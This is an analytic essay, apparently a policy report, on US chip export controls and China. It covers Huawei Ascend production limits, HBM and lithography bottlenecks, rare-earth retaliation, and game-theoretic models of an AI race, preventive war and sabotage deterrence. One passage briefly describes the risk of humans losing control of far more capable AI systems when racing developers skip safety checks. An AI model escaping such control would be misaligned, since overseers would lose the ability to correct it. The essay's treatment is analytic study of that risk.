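The 950PR does not use HBM, so the HBM shortage does not affect it. Huawei designed it for the stage at which an AI model processes a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Chinese firms' foreign HBM comes largely from a stockpile of more than 10 million stacks that they built up before Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

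Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its source. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM and that smugglers bring some into China through Hong Kong.

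The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The 950DT has about half the computing power of the H100, which went on sale in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 series. The B300 probably costs about twice as much, so its speed advantage per dollar is only 3.4 times, and the two may be equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips together, with 384 in a system it introduced in 2025 compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This helps with some tasks, but the larger system uses more power and spends more time moving data between chips.

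SMIC, which makes most of the new Ascend dies, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips. It also throws away more of what it makes. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

At a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of 6.65 cm² dies would work, compared with 45 percent of 4 cm² dies. Huawei shrank its dies by about that much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to improve yield. Production is also slower at SMIC, where an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

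Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has become the largest source of new AI computing power in China, measured by rated performance. One reason is that Nvidia's official sales stopped. Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share range from just under 60 percent before H200 sales opened to 8 percent in a later figure from Forkast, and both may leave out smuggled or rented chips. China is still far behind the United States, which has received about 72 percent of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022, roughly seven times China's share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

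### Why controls on machines and memory matter more

A ban on accelerators sends customers to Huawei. As long as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's scarcest input, the extra demand raises its prices and profits but not the number of HBM-equipped chips it makes. If Huawei could make more chips, the ban would quickly produce a strong competitor.

Huawei and its suppliers can still invest those profits, so controls on machines and memory delay substitution without removing the incentive for it. The delay could be long because, without EUV machines, SMIC must print the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and adds errors. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at roughly a 5-nanometre process until at least 2030, and doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

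Memory is improving faster. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of how this would change Nvidia's advantage if Huawei used only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
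| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The last row is the product of the two above it. China would remove most of its memory disadvantage in two years, but its chips would deliver less computing power per gigabyte because SMIC could not match TSMC. The controls on lithography would then matter more than those on memory. Smuggled HBM would make little difference. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much HBM as China's own factories could supply in 2028, it would produce about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

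Washington weakened its controls by restricting HBM two years after accelerators. When a government bans a finished product first, the target learns which inputs to stockpile, and the delay gave Chinese firms time to stockpile HBM.

Controls on inputs also encourage substitution further up the chain. CXMT can count on selling Huawei all the HBM it can make, and Chinese toolmakers can expect similar demand from SMIC. The leverage from controls on chipmaking tools lasts longer because the tools are harder to copy than the chips.

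### Needing fewer chips

Developers short of accelerators can also find ways to use fewer of them. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, and adapted its methods to use it more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably drove many such innovations in China, and notes that developers have begun to run some models, and train a few, on domestic chips.

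In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this response in data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Around major American policy events, weekly copies of a typical language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

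The timing fits, but other events, such as the release of popular models, could have had the same effect. Copying code also isn't evidence of a better model. China had promoted open collaboration in technology since at least 2015, so the controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

Efficient training methods rarely stay in one country. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for training, a Chinese developer with 10 units can do what used to take 20, and an American rival with 100 can do what used to take 200. The ratio between them stays the same, but the Chinese developer reaches any fixed level of ability sooner. Efficiency gains therefore undermine controls meant to keep China below some dangerous threshold more than controls meant to preserve a lead.

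Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, save chips in a different way. A company in Brazil that downloads Alibaba's Qwen runs it on its own hardware, so Alibaba gains a user without needing more chips. Other developers also improve the model at their own expense. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official release of the same size, with the largest gains among small models. A Chinese start-up can begin with one of these versions and avoid the cost of training from scratch.

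In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. This takes far less computing power than having the weaker model learn the same skills by trial and error. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that a medium-sized model trained on answers from its R1 model solved 72.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 47 percent for the same model trained by trial and error.

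Export controls on chips can't prevent distillation, because the developer needs only another model's answers. American companies can block suspicious accounts, but a customer collecting answers for training may look much like any other heavy user. Distillation still leaves the developer dependent on someone else's model, and it works better for catching up than for taking the lead.

None of these methods removes the need for chips once a model is popular. Answering questions from millions of users, or running AI agents for hours, takes a lot of computing power even if the developer trained the model cheaply. A chip shortage may therefore affect how widely Chinese companies can offer their models more than how good the models are.

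### How long could the leverage last?

The strongest case for durable leverage is that Nvidia's chips keep improving while China tries to catch up. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years. At that rate, a chip four years behind is about seven times slower, which is close to the present gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950. The total computing power of all AI chips sold has grown even faster, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei would have to increase the computing power it sells at that rate just to keep its share.

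Without foreign HBM, production might hardly grow. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, little more than in 2026 and roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, also needs more memory. It is due in early 2027 and will have 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for a third as many chips.

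If this view is right, Ascend output will stall in 2027 as the stockpile runs out, Huawei's output will stay below about 5 percent of Nvidia's until at least 2028, and Chinese companies will keep paying extra for smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

The strongest case that the leverage is temporary starts from what China would lose without American chips, rather than how far Huawei trails Nvidia. To resist a threat, China needs only enough computing power for the uses it values most, and better methods keep lowering that amount. The shift to domestic chips would also be hard to reverse. Once Beijing has paid for memory factories and Chinese engineers have learned to program Ascend chips, the factories and skills will remain even if Washington lifts every restriction.

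If this view is right, CXMT will meet its expansion targets, leading Chinese developers will train their best models on Ascend within a few years, and Nvidia won't recover its old market share even if Washington lets it sell freely. The stalled H200 sales fit the last prediction, but they are weak evidence on their own because Beijing might be delaying approval to get better terms.

The production figures suggest that export controls can keep denying China advanced AI chips at least until 2028. The bargaining leverage from finished accelerators seems to be fading much sooner, because Beijing is willing to make Chinese companies wait for the Nvidia chips they still want. Chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) give Washington more leverage because Beijing can't yet replace them. Huawei's Ascend output in 2027 will be the first good test of how long that remains true, since the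 company will have little stockpiled HBM left.

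## Retaliation and the damage that returns to the controlling side

American industry depends on China for materials it can't quickly get elsewhere, so Beijing can respond to US chip restrictions by restricting mineral exports. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners at each layer of the AI industry. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

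### Power in both directions

Elliott and Jackson measure power as the target's loss divided by the controller's. Two countries can each have a lot of power over the other, they note, through different supply chains. Their example of a small industry that supports a lot of production abroad is China's rare-earth metals and magnets. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strongest permanent magnets. China's exports of all the products it restricts were worth only a little over $11 billion in 2025, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026).

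Suppose a chip ban costs the target 1 percent of its GDP and the controller 0.1 percent, a ratio of 10. The target then bans magnet exports, which costs the controller 0.6 percent and itself 0.1 percent. The target has lost 1.1 percent in total and the controller 0.7 percent, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. A model of the chip ban alone would include most of the target's loss but only a seventh of the controller's.

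Retaliation can also continue for several rounds. If every cut-off does the same damage, L, and provokes another with probability q, then:

expected total damage = L ÷ (1 − q)

If each round of retaliation causes damage L and has a probability q of leading to another, the expected total damage is twice L when q is 0.5 and five times L when q is 0.8. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) counted five rounds of escalation between the United States and China in 2025, though these began with tariffs rather than chip controls. In the first round, China answered a 10 percent tariff partly by requiring export licences for five minerals. The damage per round may also grow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected each new set of Chinese mineral restrictions to be more harmful and harder to offset than the last.

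Adding separate estimates can overstate the harm if two bans hit the same product. A carmaker that loses 20 percent of its chips and 30 percent of its magnets makes 30 percent fewer cars, not 50 percent. Fear of retaliation may also stop a government from imposing a ban.

### Gallium and germanium

China modelled its 2020 Export Control Law heavily on the American system, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. China first used minerals in the chip dispute in July 2023, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licences. The Netherlands had just restricted sales of some ASML machines to China. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States. It also tightened its checks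 on graphite exports.

Prices outside China rose, but production continued. Aguilar, Darracq-Pariès and colleagues (2026), in *Rare earths, hard choices*, found that the restrictions had no material effect on US use of gallium and germanium. They give three reasons why such bans often do little: China avoids pushing so hard that buyers leave for good, goods can travel through third countries, and firms can use their stocks, recycle or redesign products. Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips have relied on much the same methods. Washington kept its memory controls, so China gained no obvious concession from the metals ban until the ban became part of a larger bargain in 2025.

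### The rare-earth controls of 2025

The rare-earth controls did much more damage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced very high tariffs, China required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that exports fell sharply in April and May, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed factories. In mid-May the US Commerce Department issued guidance on the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. CSIS says that China then stopped rare-earth exports entirely, affecting every country.

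China later granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months, though magnets made elsewhere stayed much more expensive. In late May, Washington had told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It gave up that restriction in early July as part of a deal that included rare earths. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that month that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were connected to the agreement on magnets.

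This is the clearest case in which retaliation won relief from chip controls, and timing helps to explain why. A car factory uses up magnets every day, so a cut-off can close it within weeks, while a cloud company that can't buy new accelerators can keep running its old ones. If both sides cut supply at once, the United States would probably suffer damage first, even if China eventually lost more.

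In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and extended the controls to goods made abroad. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to trade parts that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. The United States already used the same approach for chips under its foreign direct product rule. Geopolitechs recounts that Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the dispute "China versus the world". China suspended the October controls before they could do much damage, but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

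### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the US Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. The same day, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. It cited concerns about how the company was run and denied acting at Washington's request.

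On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Around 70 percent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of its products. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. Early in November, after Trump met Xi in South Korea, Beijing began to grant exemptions and some deliveries resumed. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

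Supplies didn't return to normal right away, because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory in a separate disagreement over payment and control. The case fits Elliott and Jackson's short-run model well, because a shortage of very cheap parts stopped production of expensive cars. It also shows how poorly a two-country model can predict who will suffer, since the dispute involved an American rule, a Dutch company and a Japanese carmaker's factory in Mexico.

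### The truce and the chip rule of November 2026

At the South Korean summit, the two governments agreed to pause many of these measures for a year. China suspended its October rare-earth controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) restores the restrictions automatically the next day unless the bureau acts again. China therefore got Washington to pause a new restriction, but the main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines stayed in force.

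The truce didn't stop retaliation over other issues. In June 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its list of companies it links to China's military, China barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American firms. They included the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In August, China tightened controls on drone parts after new American restrictions on Chinese products. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) lists China's other measures.

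After a year, China and the United States extended their main pauses by two months. China kept its October 2025 rare-earth controls suspended until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the US Bureau of Industry and Security kept its Affiliates Rule suspended until the same date. The pause never covered China's April 2025 licence requirements for seven rare earths, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

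A week later Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). By early December, it had announced no countermeasures aimed at the rule. On 24 November it even extended its pause of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, while keeping a ban on sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

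The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation. That is plausible, but Beijing may also want to keep its controls available as a threat. Both of its mineral pauses end before 17 February, the deadline for data centres with Chinese customers to get American licences. If Washington starts enforcing the licence rule strictly, China can restore its controls just by letting the pauses expire.

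The threat of retaliation already seems to affect American policy. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects worry about Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to either tighter controls or a deal. In its scenarios, strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences would raise America's computing power in 2027 from 6 times that of Chinese firms to 12 times. If fear of a magnet ban prevents those measures, China will have gained a lot of computing power without imposing the ban.

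### Estimates of the damage

The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's rare-earth controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion in the United States and a similar amount in Europe. Carmaking accounts for over $3 trillion of the total. These figures measure the value of goods that need rare earths, so they are close to the upper limit in Elliott and Jackson's short-run model. Losses would be that large only if supply stopped completely for a year and nobody had stocks or substitutes.

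Aguilar and colleagues, most of them economists at the European Central Bank, studied a milder case. In their scenario, China restricts rare earths and magnets for 18 months, with the largest cuts to countries politically distant from it. Eighteen months is long enough for most buyers to run out of stock but too short to build a full replacement industry.

The analysis combines a model of production in industries that use rare earths, a model of a whole economy, and a model that traces shortages between countries and industries. American output falls by an estimated 0.3 to 0.6 percent, or about $90 billion to $180 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. The production model gives losses of up to 1 percent, depending on how easily firms can replace rare earths. It assumes this is difficult, with a central elasticity of substitution of 0.10. Inflation rises temporarily in the United States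 and the euro area.

China's GDP rises at first in these simulations, because Chinese manufacturers still get the materials that their foreign rivals lack. The gain fades as foreign demand weakens and buyers find other supplies. If the model is right, short-term economic losses would do little to discourage Beijing from retaliating. Elliott and Jackson's ratio could not be used for this period, because it divides by China's loss and China would have none at first. But the estimate covers only one set of restrictions. Aguilar and colleagues warn that mineral controls could provoke retaliation in other industries, which would add to the losses on both sides.

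Rabobank's *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry*, written when the 2023 gallium controls were new, examined which industries could spread a shock most widely. It treated trade between 45 industries in 67 economies as a network of 3,015 nodes. It ranked the nodes by eigenvector centrality, which is high when a node trades heavily with other central nodes, separately for purchases and sales, then averaged the two rankings.

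Electronics in Taiwan and South Korea ranked high for economies of their size, and the Dutch sector ranked about 600th. Rabobank concluded that the Dutch and Chinese restrictions would probably affect other industries too. But its data had no separate category for semiconductors, so Rabobank combined electronics, electrical equipment and machinery. The ranking also leaves out stocks and substitutes. The small effect of the gallium controls suggests that a central industry can get through a shortage if it has enough of either.

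Retaliation could also reduce the supply of chips. Chipmakers polish wafers with rare-earth powders, and the IEA lists data centres among the users of rare-earth magnets. Enlit World reports that the IEA also found some form of restriction already in place on gallium, germanium, indium and antimony, which semiconductors, robots and AI equipment need. A severe mineral ban could therefore delay chips for American customers, and it might leave Nvidia with fewer to sell to anyone else, including buyers in China.

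### Allies and bystanders

China can hurt countries that had little say in the American rules. After China's April 2025 controls, its reported rare-earth exports fell most to countries politically close to Washington, according to Aguilar and colleagues. In January 2026 China also tightened controls on dual-use goods going to Japan, which makes chipmaking machines and materials that the American coalition needs.

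South Korea is exposed to both Beijing and Washington because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that use American machines. Beijing could put pressure on the factories, and Washington could cut off their supplies. Taiwan has already lost sales of chips and equipment to China. The Netherlands has faced pressure over both ASML and Nexperia.

In Southeast Asia, most of the damage has come from Washington, through the new licence requirements and halted server shipments that Nanos and colleagues describe. Rhodium Group says the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other organisations in the region on the Entity List in late November. A Malaysian data centre with only local customers may lose chips and loans because of how other companies used their chips.

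These costs matter because American leverage depends on every essential member of the coalition. China can weaken that leverage by making cooperation too expensive for just one of them.

So far, the coalition has mostly held. The Dutch government gave way over Nexperia but kept its restrictions on ASML, and no major ally has openly resumed sales of the most advanced tools to China. Beijing may have helped keep its opponents together by restricting rare earths for every country. Bessent used the October 2025 controls to appeal to allies, which was easier because the controls threatened all of them. Allies would find it harder to stay united if Beijing banned rare-earth exports to one country and offered to lift the ban if that country left the coalition.

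### Does retaliation use up China's leverage?

Mineral controls give buyers a reason to find other suppliers, just as chip controls give China a reason to make its own accelerators. UnHerd (2025) made this argument when China announced the October controls. A White House economic adviser quoted in Semafor's *China rare-earth export curbs risk $6.5 trillion in production* (2026) went further, saying China's leverage came from persuading the world it was the only supplier.

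There is some evidence that export controls can hurt the country that imposes them. Reuters (2026) reports, citing the IEA, that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025, and could fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule. Public financing for new mineral projects more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to use less rare earth material, and its demand is now 30 percent lower than it was then.

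Alternative rare earth suppliers don't need to match Chinese prices to be useful. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, according to IEA's *Policy pathways* (2026). Even a tenfold rise would add less than half a percent. China can therefore stop a car factory only if carmakers can't get enough magnets elsewhere at any price. Higher chip prices matter much more to an AI developer, because accelerators make up a large part of its costs.

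China's share of the world's sintered permanent magnet production rose from about half in 2005 to 94 percent in 2024, even though the 2010 restrictions had shown the danger of relying on China. Once Chinese exports resumed, manufacturers had little reason to keep paying more for magnets from elsewhere. They could return to Chinese suppliers again after the 2025 restrictions unless governments subsidise the new factories or require manufacturers to buy from them.

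The IEA estimates that existing mines and plants outside China, with their planned expansions, would meet about half of the demand outside China for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of the demand for refined ones, and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. New projects would narrow these gaps but not close them. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* puts planned magnet production at one third of expected mine output. If only new mines are built, buyers might therefore still have to send their ore to China.

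Beijing can also slow its competitors. The IEA says few companies outside China make the equipment for refining rare earths and producing magnets, and delivery can take several years. China's June 2026 restrictions on MP Materials and USA Rare Earth could make it harder for the two companies to get some of that equipment and material.

Stockpiles would be a quicker defence. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net running cost of about $200 million. Someone would still have to buy the material first, and China could use its licences to limit how much foreign buyers stored. But a year's supply would remove much of China's advantage in a short confrontation, when the threat of factory closures is strongest.

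### Which industry can others rebuild sooner?

| Stage | Present concentration | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth refining | China, 85% in 2025 | China's share could fall to 70% by 2035 |
| Permanent magnets | China, 94% in 2024 | Existing plants elsewhere would meet under 20% of outside demand in 2035 |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, up to about 90% | SMIC probably stays near 5 nanometres until at least 2030 |
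| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | A Chinese rival looks unlikely before 2030 |

Rare-earth processing is difficult and polluting, but companies in several countries already know how to do it. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. TSMC alone invested about $41 billion in 2025. The main obstacle is persuading investors to build plants that could lose their customers whenever China resumes cheap exports.

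Advanced chipmaking takes longer to build up, even with full access to the technology. TSMC had ASML's machines and its own experienced engineers, but its first advanced factory in Arizona, announced in May 2020, didn't begin volume production until late 2024. China would also have to develop the machines. ASML delivered early EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in mass production only around 2019. China may need less time because it can learn from ASML's example, but it has to do without many of ASML's suppliers.

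American and allied leverage over EUV machines will therefore probably outlast China's leverage over refining, provided Western governments keep paying for alternatives. The outcome for magnets is less certain, because so few factories are planned. The American position is weakest in finished accelerators. Beijing is already willing to delay purchases of Nvidia's chips, while carmakers outside China will need Chinese magnets for years.

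## Whether controls make a dangerous AI race more likely

Export controls can also change how governments see each other. If leaders in Beijing or Washington believe that falling behind in AI would endanger their country, they may accept risks that estimates of lost output don't include. An AI race is destabilising when fear of falling behind leads rivals to cut safety work or consider sabotage or force. Ordinary competition between companies counts only if it has one of those effects.

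Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a country that joins an AI race. Its rival may win, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of AI systems far more capable than humans. A race increases the third danger because developers can build a powerful AI faster if they don't stop to check that it will do what people want.

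Supply models can estimate how large a gap the controls create, how long it lasts and who is hurt. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement would raise American computing power in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. If both sides' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as the world total has done recently, the gap in time would be:

years behind = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)

China is 2.0 years behind at a ratio of 6 and 2.7 years behind at a ratio of 12, so strict enforcement would add about nine months to its lag. The gap between finished AI models is shorter, because developers can copy methods and train on other models' answers.

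Supply models leave out what each government wants, what it believes about the other and what its armed forces could do. Most theories that cover these factors come from the study of war.

### The size of the lead and the fear of losing

The standard model of AI teams cutting safety to win a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

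The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, called enmity (e). A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The team behind can overtake by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than the lead. Its own AI would then be safe with probability s − lead, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to it. Overtaking pays if the first number is larger, which happens when s is above lead ÷ e. The leader therefore chooses:

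safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

Export controls could change both the lead and the enmity between competitors. If they widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and leave enmity at 0.4, the risk falls from 50 to 25 percent. If they also raise enmity to 0.6, the risk stays at 50 percent, and at 0.8 it rises to 63 percent. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

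Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.3. If both teams know both capabilities, safety averages 0.2, the same as the average lead. When the teams know that the race is close, a small cut in safety is sure to decide it, whereas a team that is guessing may cut safety without gaining anything. But in this example, teams that know the lead is above 0.3 choose more safety than teams that know neither capability.

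In the model, teams can't gain capability over time, attack each other or agree to slow down, and nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on its scale. The model is useful for predicting the direction of an effect but not for estimating a probability.

### When a declining country has a reason to act early

A country may also respond to a growing gap by attacking before the gap gets any wider. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War wastes lives and money, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. But a country that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous later, when it will be able to take more. The declining country does better by fighting now if:

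value of fighting now > most the rising side can give now + value of fighting later

Suppose two countries dispute something that yields 10 a year. It is worth 100 in total, because each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before. A war would settle the dispute permanently and leave each side 15 worse off. The declining country has a 50 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 35 to it.

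If the declining country's chance of winning falls to 45 percent next year and stays there, fighting later will be worth 30, or 27 in today's terms. The rising country can also give up this year's 10, so peace is worth up to 37 to the declining country, and both sides can avoid war. If the chance falls to 40 percent, peace is worth at most 32.5, and the declining country attacks. The threshold is about 43 percent. The speed of the decline matters because a rising country can compensate its rival year by year if the decline is slow.

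Nuclear weapons change the calculation by making war more harmful. If the harm were 60 instead of 15, fighting would be worth less than nothing. No loss of power would make it attractive unless a country expected peace to bring something worse than losing the dispute, such as the overthrow of its government.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast.

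Because accelerators last for years, chip controls by themselves usually shift power slowly, which makes an early attack less likely. The danger would grow if AI began to speed up its own development, because a modest gap in computing power could then become a large gap in military power within months. By slowing China, controls could also give American leaders less reason to act rashly if they feared being overtaken.

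Chips could even be part of a settlement. Delivering them to China is a concession Washington can't reverse, whereas it can stop rentals at any time.

### Trade expectations and the oil embargo of 1941

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Some argue that countries don't attack partners they profit from, while others argue that dependence on a foreign supplier makes a country insecure. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) reconciles the two views by looking at what leaders expect. A dependent country has good reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue, but its dependence becomes a reason to fight if it expects to be cut off.

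As a simple formula, with q as the chance that trade continues:

expected value of peace = q × gains from trade − (1 − q) × damage from a cut-off

Suppose a country gains 40 from trade and would lose 60 from a cut-off. Peace is worth 40 if the country is sure that trade will continue, but nothing if it puts the probability of that, q, at 0.6. If it values war at −10, it would prefer to fight once q fell below 0.5, even if trade were still flowing normally.

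Copeland's best-known case is Japan in 1941. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. In 1940, as Japan's war in China continued, Washington began restricting exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal. In July 1941, as Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil purchases, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut Japan off. Japan had less than two years of oil in stock. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

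Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Some argue that officials created one by refusing every request under a flexible licensing system. Similarly, some banks and chip sellers have gone further than the November 2026 rule requires. Philip Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule also gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Broad discretion makes future supply harder to predict, which in Copeland's theory can matter as much as current supply.

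In other ways, the comparison is weak:

- Oil is used up, so Japan's navy would have stopped when its stocks ran out. Chinese data centres can keep running the accelerators they have.
- Japan could hope to capture oilfields and use them. Capturing a chip factory doesn't provide the foreign machines, materials and engineers that it needs.
- Japan was already fighting a war of conquest in China, and the embargo was a response to it.
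- China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

China also makes a growing number of its own chips, even if they are worse. That reduces its dependence and therefore the pressure to fight over a cut-off. Copeland's theory would be more worrying if, in a crisis, Washington threatened to stop a much wider range of Chinese trade.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes how the threat of sabotage might deter rival states from making a bid for dominance through AI. States could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on each other's projects and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy,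 and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

For this to work, a state must think sabotage likely enough to spoil its bid:

chance of sabotage × loss if sabotaged > chance of success × gain from success

If success is worth 100 and a sabotaged attempt is worth −50, the chance of sabotage must be above two thirds to deter the project. The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat, so it must fear the project more than the retaliation.

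Rendall and colleagues find both conditions doubtful. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and missile strikes on data centres could start a nuclear war. Governments also can't count AI capability as they count aircraft or missiles, so they might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The scheme could encourage the attacks it is meant to prevent if a government persuaded itself that its rival's next training run would be decisive.

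Export controls may make the US less likely to sabotage Chinese AI projects, because they offer a peaceful way to slow those projects. But they may also make China more likely to sabotage American ones. China has no equally direct way to slow American projects, since restricting mineral exports would affect American AI only indirectly. If Chinese leaders became frightened enough, sabotage might look like their best option.

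Controls also affect what each side knows about the other. If the November 2026 rule drives Chinese developers from rented chips, which American companies can monitor, to chips in China, American officials will know less about their work. Uncertainty about a rival's progress is one reason a government might act on a false alarm.

### The case that controls make a race safer

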